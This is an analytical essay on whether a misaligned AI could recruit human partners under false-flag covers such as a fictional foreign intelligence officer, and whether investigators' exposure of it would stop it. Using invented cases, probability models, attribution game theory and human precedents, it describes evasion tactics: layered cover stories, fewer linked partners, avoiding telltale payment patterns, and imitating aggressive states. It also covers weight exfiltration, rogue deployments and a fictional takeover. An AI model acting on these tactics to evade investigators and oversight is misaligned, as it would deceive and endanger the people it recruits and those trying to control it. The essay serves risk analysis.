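# Whether a misaligned AI could pass itself off as a human or state sponsor, and whether exposure would end it

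## The question and the terms it needs

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. Researchers who study the danger from such systems often suggest that one could cause harm away from computers by getting people to act for it, through payment, deception or threats. But police could arrest these helpers, who might then reveal who they worked for. Could a misaligned AI pose as a human employer or a foreign intelligence service, so that an arrested helper would name the wrong party? And if investigators discovered that an AI was behind the operation, would that end it? AI systems have already used fake identities, so at least the first question is not purely hypothetical.

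### The chain of reasoning

Both questions arise from the following argument. An AI may be very strong in cyberspace, but it has no hands, so it must recruit people for physical work. Some of those people will get caught, and they will reveal the AI. Once the authorities know about it, they will shut it down. If this is right, recruiting people is close to self-defeating for a misaligned AI, and its need for them is an unplanned safeguard.

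Even writers who reject the comforting conclusion accept that an AI could use human help. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes post, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, starts from AIs that have no bodies but can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. He expects such systems to win human allies through manipulation, blackmail or sincere promises of good treatment later. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), suggests that a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory might be enough. Both texts also mention robots, which would reduce the need for human help as they become more common.

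Few people dispute that some partners get caught. The disagreement is over whether catching a partner would expose the AI, and whether exposure would stop it. A partner here is a person or group that acts for a sponsor, knowingly or not. The sponsor is whoever directs and pays for an operation that others carry out.

The AI's chances depend heavily on those two links, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose an AI uses twenty partners, each with an independent 10 percent chance of arrest. If every arrest exposes the AI and every exposure stops it, its chance of continuing is about 12 percent (0.9 multiplied by itself twenty times). If only one arrest in ten exposes the AI, its chance rises to about 82 percent. If only half of those exposures then stop it, its chance is about 90 percent. An AI that relied on this arithmetic would be too optimistic, because real arrests are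 not independent. Detectives who have questioned one partner know what to look for in the next.

Words such as "recruit" and "pose" come from the study of human adversaries. In *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how outsiders might detect an AI that has escaped control, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) use the same vocabulary but warn that it risks making the AI sound human. They keep it to describe behaviour in terms investigators already know, and make no claim about what goes on inside the AI.

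### False flags, brokers and cover

The owner of a café wants to know what a rival café pays its suppliers. She hires an acquaintance, who pays a waiter at the rival café to photograph the invoices. The acquaintance tells the waiter that he works for a food magazine that is preparing an article on prices. The owner is the sponsor and the waiter is her partner. The acquaintance is a broker, a go-between who passes on tasks and money and need not say for whom. The magazine is the cover, the false identity under which the sponsor deals with partners and the world. The operation is a false flag because the waiter believes that a different sponsor is behind it. If the rival learns of the photographs and asks the waiter who wanted them, the waiter will name the magazine, believing this to be true. The rival's attempt to find out who is responsible is called attribution, and so is the judgement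 he reaches.

Intelligence services use some of these terms more narrowly. The *Counterintelligence Glossary* (2014), a compilation of mostly official American definitions, defines a false-flag recruitment as one in which a person believes he is cooperating with a specific country's intelligence service but is actually working for another country's. This definition assumes that both the apparent and the actual sponsor are states. Including AI sponsors requires a wider definition, in which a false-flag operation is one run so that partners, victims or investigators believe a different sponsor is behind it.

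American usage also distinguishes "clandestine" from "covert". A clandestine operation hides the fact that anything is happening, while a covert one hides who is responsible. An arrest usually ends the first kind of secrecy but may not end the second. For example, the police may know that somebody ran a courier across the border but still be wrong about who. For a misaligned AI, it matters most to hide that it is responsible, and it can keep doing so even after losing many partners.

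Cover takes work to maintain, and the *Counterintelligence Glossary* lists documentary, technical and financial means of supporting it. Its definitions advise building a cover story out of as much truth as possible. It also defines "cover within cover", a credible confession to something less serious that explains whatever looked suspicious. An AI could layer its identities in a similar way. Its courier might at first think he works for a freight company, then come to suspect that he works for a foreign intelligence service. He or an investigator could mistake that second identity for the truth because it took effort to uncover.

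Deceiving the waiter is different from deceiving the rival. Suppose the café owner also has someone leave copies of the invoices behind a third café, hoping that the rival will find them and blame that café's owner. This is a false flag, and it is meant to deceive whoever investigates. The waiter sees a few messages and some cash, can't check them, and has a reason not to ask questions. An investigator can demand records, compare the case with earlier ones, question several people separately, and return to the case years later. He may also suspect from the start that someone planted the evidence. An AI could therefore deceive every partner it hired and still fail to deceive the police.

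The two deceptions connect through the partner's testimony. A deceived partner gives false information in good faith, so an interrogator will find no signs of lying. If the police have little other evidence, they will adopt the story the partner was told as their account of the case. If the partner instead dealt with a broker who named nobody, he can say only that he never knew who was paying. The investigators may then keep looking for longer than they would if they had a plausible culprit.

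### Four degrees of exposure

"Exposure" can mean several things, and people who disagree about its consequences sometimes mean different ones. An invented case helps separate them. Tomas, a delivery driver, answers an advertisement on a messaging app. Someone calling himself Viktor claims to be a foreign intelligence officer and offers him good money to carry parcels of computer parts across a border and leave them in lockers. Viktor is a fictional persona, and an AI writes his messages without instructions from any person.

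In the sixth week, customs officers stop Tomas and open a parcel. He tells them everything he knows, including Viktor's name and the service Viktor claimed to work for. This is partner exposure, the first degree of exposure, in which a partner is in custody or has talked. The AI has lost a courier, a parcel and an account on a messaging app. The police open an espionage case against a foreign state.

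Some months later, the investigators learn that the payments came through channels the foreign service has never used, and an informant inside the service reports that nobody there has heard of Tomas. They conclude that the apparent sponsor is not the real one. This is cover failure, the second degree. The investigators still have no reason to suspect an AI. A smuggling ring would fit the facts, as would a second state that wanted to embarrass the first.

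Identification, the third degree, comes when investigators conclude that the sponsor is an AI acting on its own. Proof that a machine wrote Viktor's messages would not be enough, because a smuggling ring can use a chatbot too. Bollinger and colleagues make the same distinction between malicious use, in which people direct an AI and remain the real adversary, and loss of control, in which the AI acts outside human direction. To get from cover failure to identification, investigators have to show that no person is directing the AI, which is hard to prove.

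At the fourth degree, location, investigators know which AI system it is and which machines it runs on. In Tomas's case, they match Viktor's messages to one company's model and trace the computer parts to a rented warehouse. Bollinger and colleagues write that an escaped AI has no ideology or circle of associates to trace, but it does have a lineage, by which they mean the laboratory that built it, the training that shaped it and the setting where it was put to work. They expect that investigators can follow this lineage early on, but that the trail will weaken as the AI acquires its own equipment. Even with the complete lineage, the police would know who made the model but would still have to find the warehouse.

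Real cases may reach the degrees out of order or stop partway. A developer's security staff might notice Viktor's messages in their own records before customs officers stop Tomas. Location would then come first, and the arrest would add little. An investigation could also stop permanently at partner exposure, with an espionage conviction and a diplomatic protest to the wrong government.

### Supervised and unsupervised copies

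Where the AI runs affects both questions. A model consists mainly of its weights, a file of learned numbers, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. Normally the developer holds the weights of its most advanced models and runs them on machines it owns or rents. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists, as one threat to a developer, a rogue human or AI copying and distributing the weights, after which the model can run without any of the developer's safeguards.

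Suppose the AI behind Viktor runs under supervision inside its developer's systems. The developer's records may include its messages to Tomas, so the cover can fail as soon as somebody reads them. The developer also knows where the machines are and has the authority to stop them. If the AI is instead a copy on machines nobody supervises, investigators have no such records to read and no operator to contact. They have to find the hardware, and if there are several copies, they have to find all of them.

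However, an AI running inside a developer's building may still be unsupervised. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, by an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, examines "rogue deployments" inside AI companies. These are groups of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) running without human knowledge or permission. Such a group runs on the company's own machines, unsupervised until someone notices it, but it is still much easier to switch off than a copy in an unknown warehouse. Bollinger and colleagues describe another intermediate case, an agent that holds no weights and buys access to a model from commercial providers under a pseudonym. The provider can cut this agent off once it knows which account to close.

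Bollinger and her co-authors also consider an AI that an institution deliberately installs with wide powers over supplies or budgets, and that then drifts away from what the institution wants. Everyone knows which system is operating, so attribution is not a problem, but it is hard to recognise that its behaviour has gone wrong. Such an AI may not need a figure like Viktor, because it can give orders to staff in the institution's name.

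Loss of control is the usual term for the worst of these situations. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, compared definitions from governments and researchers and found that they differ on whether control can be regained. Several require that there be "no clear path to regaining control", while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not treat the loss as necessarily irreversible. If loss of control were permanent by definition, the definition alone would settle whether exposure could finish an escaped AI. A broader definition leaves that question open by counting any case where an AI system operates outside human oversight and regaining control is difficult or impossible. This includes the middle category that Stix and colleagues call bounded loss of control, where the damage is great and containment is difficult but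 achievable.

"Finished" also has a weaker and a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, the AI has lost its couriers and its money and may have to start again. In the stronger sense, no copy that could resume the same aims is still running.

### The answers people give

One answer to the first question is that the AI's cover would hold. If Tomas confesses, he can only tell investigators about Viktor. Karnofsky similarly argues that if human allies rent the buildings and servers, these officially belong to humans, and the authorities could find the danger very hard to detect. Investigators may also not be looking for an AI in the first place. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) describes how defence planning traditionally concentrates on states and other human groups and overlooks a powerful AI that directs itself. An officer who has a confession naming a familiar enemy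 has little reason to suspect an AI.

Others reply that the cover would fail because the partner's confession is only one piece of evidence, and the rest is much harder to fake. An AI needs computing power, money and network connections, and acquiring them leaves traces. Bollinger and colleagues consider detection from outside partly feasible, especially through traffic to the relatively few companies that run the most capable models for customers. They add that outsiders would see less of an agent running entirely on local machines. The two sides disagree about whether such traces would identify an AI or only show that someone has a lot of computers.

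Some people think exposure would be fatal to a misaligned AI because it runs on hardware that needs electricity, and the people who control the hardware and the power can turn them off. Karnofsky partly agrees. He writes that if it became obvious to everyone that AIs were trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers are. His scenario involves an enormous population of AIs acting together, and a single AI with a handful of couriers would have far fewer resources to draw on once exposed.

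The opposing answer is that exposure would come too late to matter. Karnofsky himself leans this way, because he thinks a modest amount of property safe from shutdown could house a great many AIs, spread over several sites and perhaps strong enough to make governments hesitate before attacking. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises in which participants faced an imagined cyberattack by rogue AI agents that had already spread widely. Many of them also thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. A response could even appear to succeed when it had failed. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a rogue AI that survived containment would probably not make itself known, and people would be strongly tempted to switch the disabled infrastructure back on.

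Someone can consistently believe that cover would fail but that exposure wouldn't matter, or that cover would usually hold but that a single lapse would be fatal. The two disputes are connected because the effect of exposure depends on what the AI has done by then. If the AI behind Viktor needs six months to place copies on machines nobody supervises, a cover that fails after a year has lasted long enough. But if the AI never gets off its developer's machines, the developer can still switch it off after a year of successful cover.

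## The reasoning for and against cover

### From captures to identification

Suppose an AI keeps N partners at work and replaces each one it loses. In any year the police have a chance p of catching a given partner. Each capture then has a chance q of leading to identification. If the partners are independent of one another, the chance of identification within a year is:

1 − (1 − pq)^N

In an illustrative case, an AI has 50 partners, each with a 10 percent chance of capture per year, and each capture has a 5 percent chance of leading to the AI's identification. The police would catch five partners a year on average, and would almost certainly catch at least one (99.5 percent). Yet the chance of identification would be about 22 percent in one year and 53 percent over three. The AI would have an even chance of staying unidentified for about two years and nine months.

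The low value of q combines two probabilities. If a quarter of captures lead to cover failure and a fifth of cover failures lead to identification, q is 5 percent. On those figures, the cover would have a 72 percent chance of failing within a year, so the AI's safety would depend mostly on investigators then blaming someone else.

The AI can also lower its risk by hiring fewer people. When pq is small, the result depends mainly on the product of N, p and q, so cutting the number of partners by 90 percent helps about as much as cutting q by 90 percent. The chance of identification is about 2.5 percent a year with five partners and would be 1 percent with the couple of laboratory assistants imagined in If Anyone Builds It, although people doing such unusual work might attract more attention than couriers.

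### When partners are linked

The formula treats each capture as independent, but partners often have something in common. If Viktor pays Tomas and nine other couriers from one account, detectives who trace Tomas's payments can find the other nine. They can compare the ten sets of messages and notice that Viktor told everyone the same anecdote about his daughter.

Each capture then makes identification more likely at the next one. Suppose q starts at 5 percent and rises by five points with every capture. The chance of identification is then 56 percent after five captures and 97 percent after ten, compared with 23 and 40 percent if q had stayed the same. An AI that used the simple formula and expected to last for years might last only about one year.

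A shared story can also help the AI. Ten couriers who separately name the same foreign service seem to corroborate one another, and the police may become more confident in the wrong answer with each arrest. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the cover has a flaw that exposes the AI in half of all captures, and a 90 percent chance that it has none. The average chance that a capture exposes the AI, q, is still 5 percent. But the chance of identification is now only about 9 percent in the first year and barely rises after that, because a cover that survives the first few captures is probably sound.

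Links between partners can raise or lower the AI's risk of exposure, depending on what investigators learn from each arrest. Payment records tend to hurt the AI because they lead to further records, while sincere but false testimony tends to help it. The AI could give every partner a separate account and a separate story, but it would then have to keep more stories consistent and would probably need more brokers, whom the police can also arrest.

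### Why investigators might not suspect an AI

Investigators weigh new evidence against what they already believed, so a suspect who seemed very unlikely at the start can still seem unlikely after a good deal of incriminating evidence. Bayes' rule makes this exact by multiplying each explanation's prior (the probability investigators gave it beforehand) by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation is true, then rescaling the results to add up to 100 percent.

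Suppose investigators in Tomas's case learn that a machine wrote all of Viktor's messages and that nobody has ever met him. They consider whether the sponsor is a foreign state, a criminal using AI, or an AI acting alone. The table uses invented numbers to show how two investigators would weigh the same evidence, one who starts out thinking an AI sponsor almost impossible and one who starts out giving it a 5 percent chance.

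| Who is behind Viktor | Chance of this evidence | Sceptic: before | Sceptic: after | Less sceptical: before | Less sceptical: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign state | 5% | 60% | 27% | 57% | 20% |
| A criminal using AI | 20% | 39.9% | 72% | 38% | 53% |
| An AI acting alone | 80% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% | 28% |

The evidence fits an AI acting alone far better than any other explanation, but the sceptic still puts the probability of that below 1 percent. She has gone from blaming a state to blaming a criminal, and will probably feel that she has seen through the cover. She would need five independent clues of this strength before an AI acting alone looked more likely than a criminal with a chatbot, while the less sceptical investigator would need two. Independent clues are also rarer than they seem. For instance, the facts that nobody has met Viktor and that nobody has heard his voice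 are close to being one clue.

Publicised incidents can make a sceptical investigator less sceptical. She has good reason to base her prior on recent cases, because most of the comparable cases she knows of date from before any AI could have run such an operation. If two of the forty most recent cases involved an AI acting alone, her prior should be 5 percent, whereas one such case among a thousand from all periods would suggest 0.1 percent. An event such as the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, can reduce scepticism among people who would never have read a technical report. Such reports also give grounds for less scepticism. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which examines the risks of handing AI research over to AI agents, repeats a judgement that agents inside companies plausibly have the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments.

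The record of past AI cases will understate the danger, because it includes only those that investigators correctly attributed to an AI. Whenever an AI's cover as a foreign state holds, investigators record the case as that state's work, which also gives the next investigator one more reason to suspect the state.

### How one suspect shelters another

The same thing can happen between governments. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a country that wants to punish cyberattacks but can't be sure who carried them out. The model doesn't include an AI, but it shows how a hidden attacker benefits from others' reputations.

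One defender faces several potential attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to strike, and only he knows how much he would gain. The defender then sees a signal, which stands for everything she can learn about the event, such as where the servers are and how the attackers wrote their code. The signal is noisy, so it may suggest an attack when there was none (a false alarm), miss a real attack (a detection failure) or point to the wrong attacker (misidentification). The defender decides whom to punish. She benefits if she punishes the guilty party and is worse off if she punishes an innocent one.

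With the cost of a mistake set at 1, she punishes a suspect when her benefit from punishing the guilty is greater than the probability that he is innocent. The attacker, whose cost from punishment is also 1, strikes when his gain is greater than the extra risk of punishment that striking brings. To find that extra risk, take each possible signal and multiply two numbers:

(how much likelier the signal is if he attacks than if nobody does) × (the chance that the defender punishes him after seeing it)

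Adding up the results for all the signals gives the smallest gain that would tempt him.

The defender's suspicion of one attacker depends on how often the others attack. If two countries attack equally often, each is 50 percent likely to be guilty of an incident that either could have caused. If one of them doubles its attacks, the other is only 33 percent likely to be guilty of the next such incident. A defender who punishes any country she thinks at least 40 percent likely to be guilty will now leave the country that attacks less alone, so it has less reason to hold back. Baliga and colleagues prove that when any attacker becomes more aggressive, every other attacker strikes at least as often as before. Wolitzky told MIT News that a habit of retaliating against Russia and China would give North Korea and Iran impunity.

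The paper also models false flags by letting one attacker imitate the others. Other things being equal, that attacker is more likely to imitate one who is more aggressive, or one whose attacks are easier to detect and identify. Ease of identification matters because a signal pointing to a country is more convincing when that country's attacks are easy to recognise. By this reasoning, an AI choosing a cover for Viktor would pick a foreign service that attacks often and in a recognisable style.

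Defenders can work this out too. Baliga and colleagues suggest that fear of false flags helps explain why the United States has seemed so reluctant to retaliate for intrusions attributed to China. A popular cover may therefore lead to no response at all, which would suit an AI about as well as a response against the wrong country.

### When better attribution backfires

In the model, some improvements in detecting and attributing attacks always help the defender. She gains from fewer false alarms, and from detecting more attacks if she can also tell who carried out the additional ones. She also gains when attacks she used to detect but blame on the wrong party go undetected instead, because a wrong attribution makes her evidence about everyone else less reliable.

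Other improvements can lead to more attacks. In one worked example, Iran is the defender and punishes a country only when it is more than 75 percent sure that country attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks and recognises the rest as probably Israeli. It misses a third of Saudi attacks, mistakes another third for Israeli ones and identifies the remainder with certainty. Iran is sure enough to punish whether an attack looks Israeli or Saudi, and this restrains both countries. Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it had been missing, but these look Saudi. A Saudi-looking attack no longer proves that Saudi Arabia was responsible, so Iran stops punishing Saudi Arabia, which then attacks more. Many Israeli-looking attacks are now Saudi, so Iran stops punishing Israel too. Iran now detects every Israeli attack but punishes neither country, and both attack whenever they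 can.

In the other example, American investigators discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, but they find it in only a quarter of North Korean attacks. When the code is absent, they reason that North Korea would probably have left it, so they become less willing to respond to weaker evidence. This raises the probability that North Korea attacks from 25 to 33 percent.

Investigators who look for AI sponsors could make the same mistake. Suppose they know of a payment pattern that appears in a quarter of operations run by an AI alone and in no others. Finding the pattern would show that an AI was the sponsor, but not finding it should lower the odds of an AI sponsor by only a quarter. Busy investigators working from a checklist might rule out an AI anyway. An AI that knew about the pattern could also avoid producing it, in which case its absence shouldn't lower the odds at all.

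### A sponsor missing from the list

Every potential attacker in this model is on the defender's list, but an AI acting alone may not be on a real defender's list. A defender never punishes a sponsor it has never thought of, so the chance of punishment in the formula above is zero after every signal, and so is the smallest gain that would tempt the attacker. Threats that restrain listed countries therefore have no effect on an unlisted AI, even when the defender is well informed and quick to retaliate.

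Leaving the AI off the list of suspects also makes a defender overestimate the likelihood that each of the others is responsible. Suppose that, with every suspect included, there is a 20 percent chance that an AI is behind an incident and a 64 percent chance that a particular state is. A defender who leaves out the AI spreads its 20 percent over the remaining suspects in proportion, which raises the state to 80 percent. If her threshold for retaliating is 75 percent, she would retaliate against the state, whereas with the complete list she would wait.

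Baliga and colleagues describe a similar case from 1998, when the American Defense Department found intruders in military computer networks while the United States was preparing for possible action against Iraq. The attacks appeared to come from Abu Dhabi. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the attackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Investigators did find them, which counts against the idea that an attacker nobody suspects can stay hidden indefinitely. But a misaligned AI might be harder to identify, because investigators already knew that teenagers hacked computers, and these three had home addresses.

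A defender could protect herself by reserving some probability for a sponsor she has not thought of. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, calculated how much this can matter in a related problem. An agent has located another nearby and must decide whether to strike it, collaborate with it or do neither, knowing that there may be others it has not noticed. Ten of sixteen earlier treatments of this decision assumed that the list of players was complete. In one of Dam's examples, the located agent is a known aggressor, and striking is clearly best if nobody else is involved. Over a short horizon, striking remains best whatever else the deciding agent believes, as long as it puts the chance that an unseen party will act at 44.5 percent or less. Over two hundred steps, this limit falls to 3.9 percent. Above the limit, whether striking is best depends on what the unseen party would do.

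The comparison with attribution is loose, because Dam's agent knows whom it has located and is trying to survive, while Tomas's investigators are trying to find out who hired him. But a government deciding whether to retaliate against a suspected state faces a similar difficulty. Even strong evidence about that state does not settle the decision if somebody else may be acting, and over a long conflict a small chance of an unlisted sponsor can change it.

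### The innocent state

A false flag that names a real country has a weakness because that country knows it is innocent. When the police arrest Tomas and accuse a foreign service of hiring him, that service can search its files and find no record of Viktor or the payments. The cover has then failed, at least inside one government, within weeks of the first arrest. That government also has professional investigators and a strong motive to find out who used its name. In the Jundallah case, American officials reportedly traced recruiters who had posed as CIA officers to Israel.

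A second investigation, by the accused state, could raise the AI's risk considerably. If that state had its own independent 5 percent chance of identifying the AI after each capture, the yearly chance of identification for the AI with 50 partners would rise from 22 to 39 percent. The state's real chance might be higher than 5 percent, because it already knows it is not responsible, or lower, because another country holds Tomas and his phone.

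The usual reply is that nobody will believe the denial, because guilty states issue denials too. If innocent states always deny an attack and guilty ones deny it 98 percent of the time, a victim who was 80 percent sure that a state was guilty should still be just under 80 percent sure after hearing its denial. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes the common view that uncertain attribution lets real attackers claim innocence, so victims have good reason to discount such claims. It adds that AI could make attribution harder if many attackers use similar tools or if AI can copy another attacker's style, though AI's ability to process large amounts of information might also make attribution easier.

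Evidence that a guilty state could not easily produce would be worth more. The accused service could open its payment records, or hand over an intercepted message in which Viktor contacts someone else. But few intelligence services will show their files to a rival, and the rival may suspect the message is forged. Baliga and colleagues briefly discuss communication as a possible extension of their model. An accused party will send only messages that reduce its own risk of punishment, but the defender can sometimes benefit by asking it for information that affects how she treats others. By that reasoning, a state might be a more useful witness when it is not a suspect.

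Even a state that is certain of its own innocence may not suspect an AI. With the foreign state removed from the table above, the sceptic would put a criminal using AI at 99 percent and an AI acting alone at 1 percent. The less sceptical investigator would put an AI acting alone at 34 percent. Officials in the accused state might well also suspect a rival of framing them, which would reduce the AI's share further. Some may also wonder whether a contractor or an overzealous officer did it without telling anyone.

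The objection therefore applies most strongly to an AI whose plans require the false sponsor to stay credible for years, and less to one that only needs to avoid identification. Such an AI could also choose a cover that doesn't involve a government, such as a smuggling ring or a broker who won't say whom they represent, so no foreign ministry would have its own reason to investigate.

### Takeover stories with human fronts

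Hidden human helpers appear in one of the best-known recent stories of an AI takeover. The middle of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* follows Sable, a fictional AI that copies its weights out of the company that made it. According to SuperSummary's study guide, Sable befriends lonely people, runs social media personas through human proxies, and earns wages as a remote freelancer, using generated video in job interviews. It gives sophisticated tools to criminal organisations. A human intermediary helps it put advanced robots in a remote barn, and it bribes researchers for access to biological laboratories.

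In the story, after a dangerous virus escapes from an institute in San Francisco, the authorities arrest a researcher who says that his AI suggested the work and that he believed the virus would cure diseases. But records show that the open-source model he was using had repeatedly warned him against the plan. This is a harsher test of cover than Tomas's confession, because this partner does point to an AI. The cover holds only because the investigators have records that seem to settle the matter.

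Yudkowsky and Soares do not present these details as a forecast. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, part of the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, they explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario and wanted to show how many options an escaped AI would have. Elsewhere, the supplement compares an AI that gets outside help with crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. Prison officials know who these bosses are, so the comparison has little to do with cover, but it suggests that a sponsor can keep giving orders after exposure if people are still willing to carry them out.

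Some critics think the secrecy is unnecessary. Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked on the rival scenario *AI 2027*, calls the Sable story needlessly dramatic in his *Book Review* (2025). In *AI 2027*, companies gradually hand control of the economy to a misaligned AI because doing so makes economic sense. The AI doesn't need to steal its own weights or recruit infatuated users. Alexander also objects that Sable becomes dangerous almost overnight, through an invented technique that lets it think much better when it runs on more machines at once. The pace also affects cover. If many AIs improve gradually over several years, smaller incidents will probably come first, and investigators will no longer start at 0.1 percent.

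An AI can already hire people without hiding what it is. The Decoder reported on Rentahuman.ai, a website where people list their skills and AI agents pay them for physical tasks. The outlet thought the site was probably a joke, but its founder said it had 10,000 users within 48 hours. One AI offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded place with a sign saying that an AI had paid for it. If the police stopped the sign holder, he could truthfully say that an AI had hired him, and they would still have to find out whether anyone had told it to.

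## What the record of human-run false-flag recruitment shows

### Mossad officers posing as the CIA

Human sponsors have long recruited people while posing as someone else, and a few of these operations are public in enough detail to study. One involves Jundallah, a Sunni extremist group based in Pakistan that, according to the American government, has killed Iranian officials and civilians. In January 2012 the historian Mark Perry reported in *Foreign Policy* that officers of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had recruited members of the group while pretending to work for the CIA. The officers carried American passports and plenty of dollars and met Jundallah officials in person, most notably in London.

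Perry relied on two serving officials' descriptions of American intelligence memos from the last years of George W. Bush's presidency. One official had read the memos and the other knew the case well. Four retired officers confirmed that the operation had existed. The CIA, the White House and Mossad had not commented when the article went to press. WBUR (2012), a Boston radio station, later relayed a listener's complaint that Israel had denied the story and that Perry was biased. Perry had been an unofficial adviser to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, according to Ynet's *'Mossad agents posed as CIA operatives in 2007'*. He told +972 Magazine that he would not expect Israel to confirm such a report. The story is plausible, but readers have only his sources' word for what the memos contain.

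The CIA's position is the most useful part of the case because the agency was falsely accused of being the sponsor. Reports in 2007 and 2008 claimed it was secretly supporting Jundallah on White House orders. According to Perry's sources, these reports were investigated and rejected in the memos. The United States had barred even incidental contact with the group, and CIA officers in the field had reported that Israelis were doing the recruiting. The finding reached the CIA's head of operations and then Bush, who was reportedly furious.

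So the CIA, the accused sponsor, cleared itself and identified the real one. The Israelis made this easier by recruiting "nearly in the open", as one intelligence officer put it, where American officers could see them. If an AI had sent the same offers as messages, there would have been no meeting in London to notice, and the CIA might have established only its own innocence.

The inquiry also did little to improve the CIA's reputation at the time, since its results stayed secret for years. They came out two days after a bomb killed an Iranian nuclear scientist in Tehran. MERIP (2012), a Middle East research organisation, observed that the Obama administration seemed anxious to distance itself from that killing. An Iranian official could reasonably have suspected the Americans of leaking a story that suited them.

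It is unclear whether the cover ever deceived Iran. The emptywheel post *Foreign Policy's "False Flag"* criticised Perry for not explaining whom the Israelis wanted to deceive. Jundallah's members were one target. The White House worried that the operation put Americans at risk, which makes sense only if Iran was likely to blame the United States. But Perry does not report what Iranian investigators concluded.

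### Russia's hired saboteurs

Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe provides many more cases. European governments expelled many Russian intelligence officers after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the Russian services turned to hiring people online. The campaign was still going on in October 2026, when *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) described Moscow's attempt to rebuild its networks.

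The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research foundation, tracks these attacks with the think tank GLOBSEC. Its *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) counts 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, including arson, parcel bombs and vandalism. Poland had the most, with 31, followed by France with 20. The researchers also collected information on 172 perpetrators, about 95 percent of whom had no formal affiliation with Russian intelligence. Almost all of them wanted money, and around 90 percent acted with at least one other person.

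These people differed in what they knew about their sponsor. Twenty-five of them were 21 or younger, and recruiters lured many of these under false pretences, often without revealing who the real client was. By contrast, 26 perpetrators held clearly pro-Kremlin views, and all but one knew they were working for Russian intelligence. Some had approached the Russian services themselves.

A smaller number of cases were false flags in the full sense. In January 2025, vandals painted Islamophobic graffiti on several Islamic sites in London. ICCT links this to Russian-backed Telegram channels whose operators posed as right-wing extremists and offered money for attacks on mosques and police vehicles. In another case, after a hired arsonist failed, his handlers advertised a bounty in a white supremacist group, falsely claiming that people of colour lived in the target house. Anyone who took up that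 offer would have thought he was serving his own cause, and could not have identified a Russian sponsor to the police if caught.

More often, recruits received no cover story. In *'Make a Molotov Cocktail'* (2024), an investigation by the journalists' network OCCRP, a German security official said that low-level agents often can't tell whether they are working for organised crime or a secret service. Hans Jakob Schindler, a terrorism expert, told Euronews (2025) that people hired for a single job have little understanding of how Russian intelligence is organised. Even a recruit who testifies fully and honestly may be able to give investigators only a username.

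In *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe*, Schuurman (2026) analysed 145 low-level agents and their connections. Intelligence officers seem to work through handlers and intermediaries, who deal with the agents. More than a third of the agents took part in several operations, and over a quarter worked in several countries. Reusing people gives investigators more chances to connect one case with another. Schuurman also found that Russian officers were inconsistent about security and sometimes exposed direct links between agents and the Russian services. The article itself, *Russia's low-level agents*, concludes that this limits Moscow's ability to claim ignorance.

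### How investigators got from the recruit to Russia

These studies describe several ways a capture led to the sponsor, but none reports how often that happened. Some of those ways would be less useful against an AI.

Tracing payments works well for linking cases but less well for identifying a sponsor. *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing* (2026), from the British defence research institute RUSI, summarises a Warsaw workshop with police, academics and journalists. In one case, three saboteurs had each received about $1,000 in cryptocurrency from the same broker's account. Analysts traced all three payments to one source, probably a currency dealer in Ukraine. In another, a recruiter paid a Canadian teenager, Laken Pavan, about $600 for reconnaissance in Poland. That trail ended at a pool of funds from thousands of people, and RUSI says only that the recruiter is believed to have worked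 for the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Authorities also tend to identify a handler's account only after making an arrest.

A handler who runs many agents is a better lead, at least if he is a real person. UNITED24 Media's *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia. By Night, He Recruited Saboteurs* identifies a Cuban-born dance instructor in Russia as the recruiter of at least a dozen agents in four EU countries. ICCT describes two arson attempts in Lithuania in September 2024 that involved a Colombian go-between in Spain, and connects the attackers to other Colombians who carried out sabotage in Poland and the Czech Republic. Ukrainian refugees from occupied areas often heard from someone they had known before the war who now worked for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Unlike Tomas, who had only Viktor's invented name, a recruit in that position can give the police a real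 name and a home town.

Motive sometimes suggests Russian involvement before investigators have captured anyone. ICCT concludes that support for Ukraine is the most important factor in where the attacks happen. Poland's prime minister blamed Russian intelligence within days of an explosion on the Warsaw–Lublin railway line in November 2025, although two suspects had fled to Belarus. Russia's consulate in Bonn shut on 1 September 2026, after a failed attack on Leipzig airport in August. YAC News' *Germany attacked by Russian saboteurs, Russia consulate shuts down* (2026) reported two days later that investigators had identified only two of at least four suspects and doubted they would arrest any.

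Investigators can identify a sponsor from motive when the sponsor wants something distinctive. Few organisations other than the Russian state would want to burn down warehouses full of aid for Ukraine. Viktor's parcels of computer parts would be useful to a foreign state, a smuggling ring or an AI, so motive would not show which of them was behind the parcels. If an AI's tasks made no sense for its supposed sponsor, investigators would have a reason to doubt the cover.

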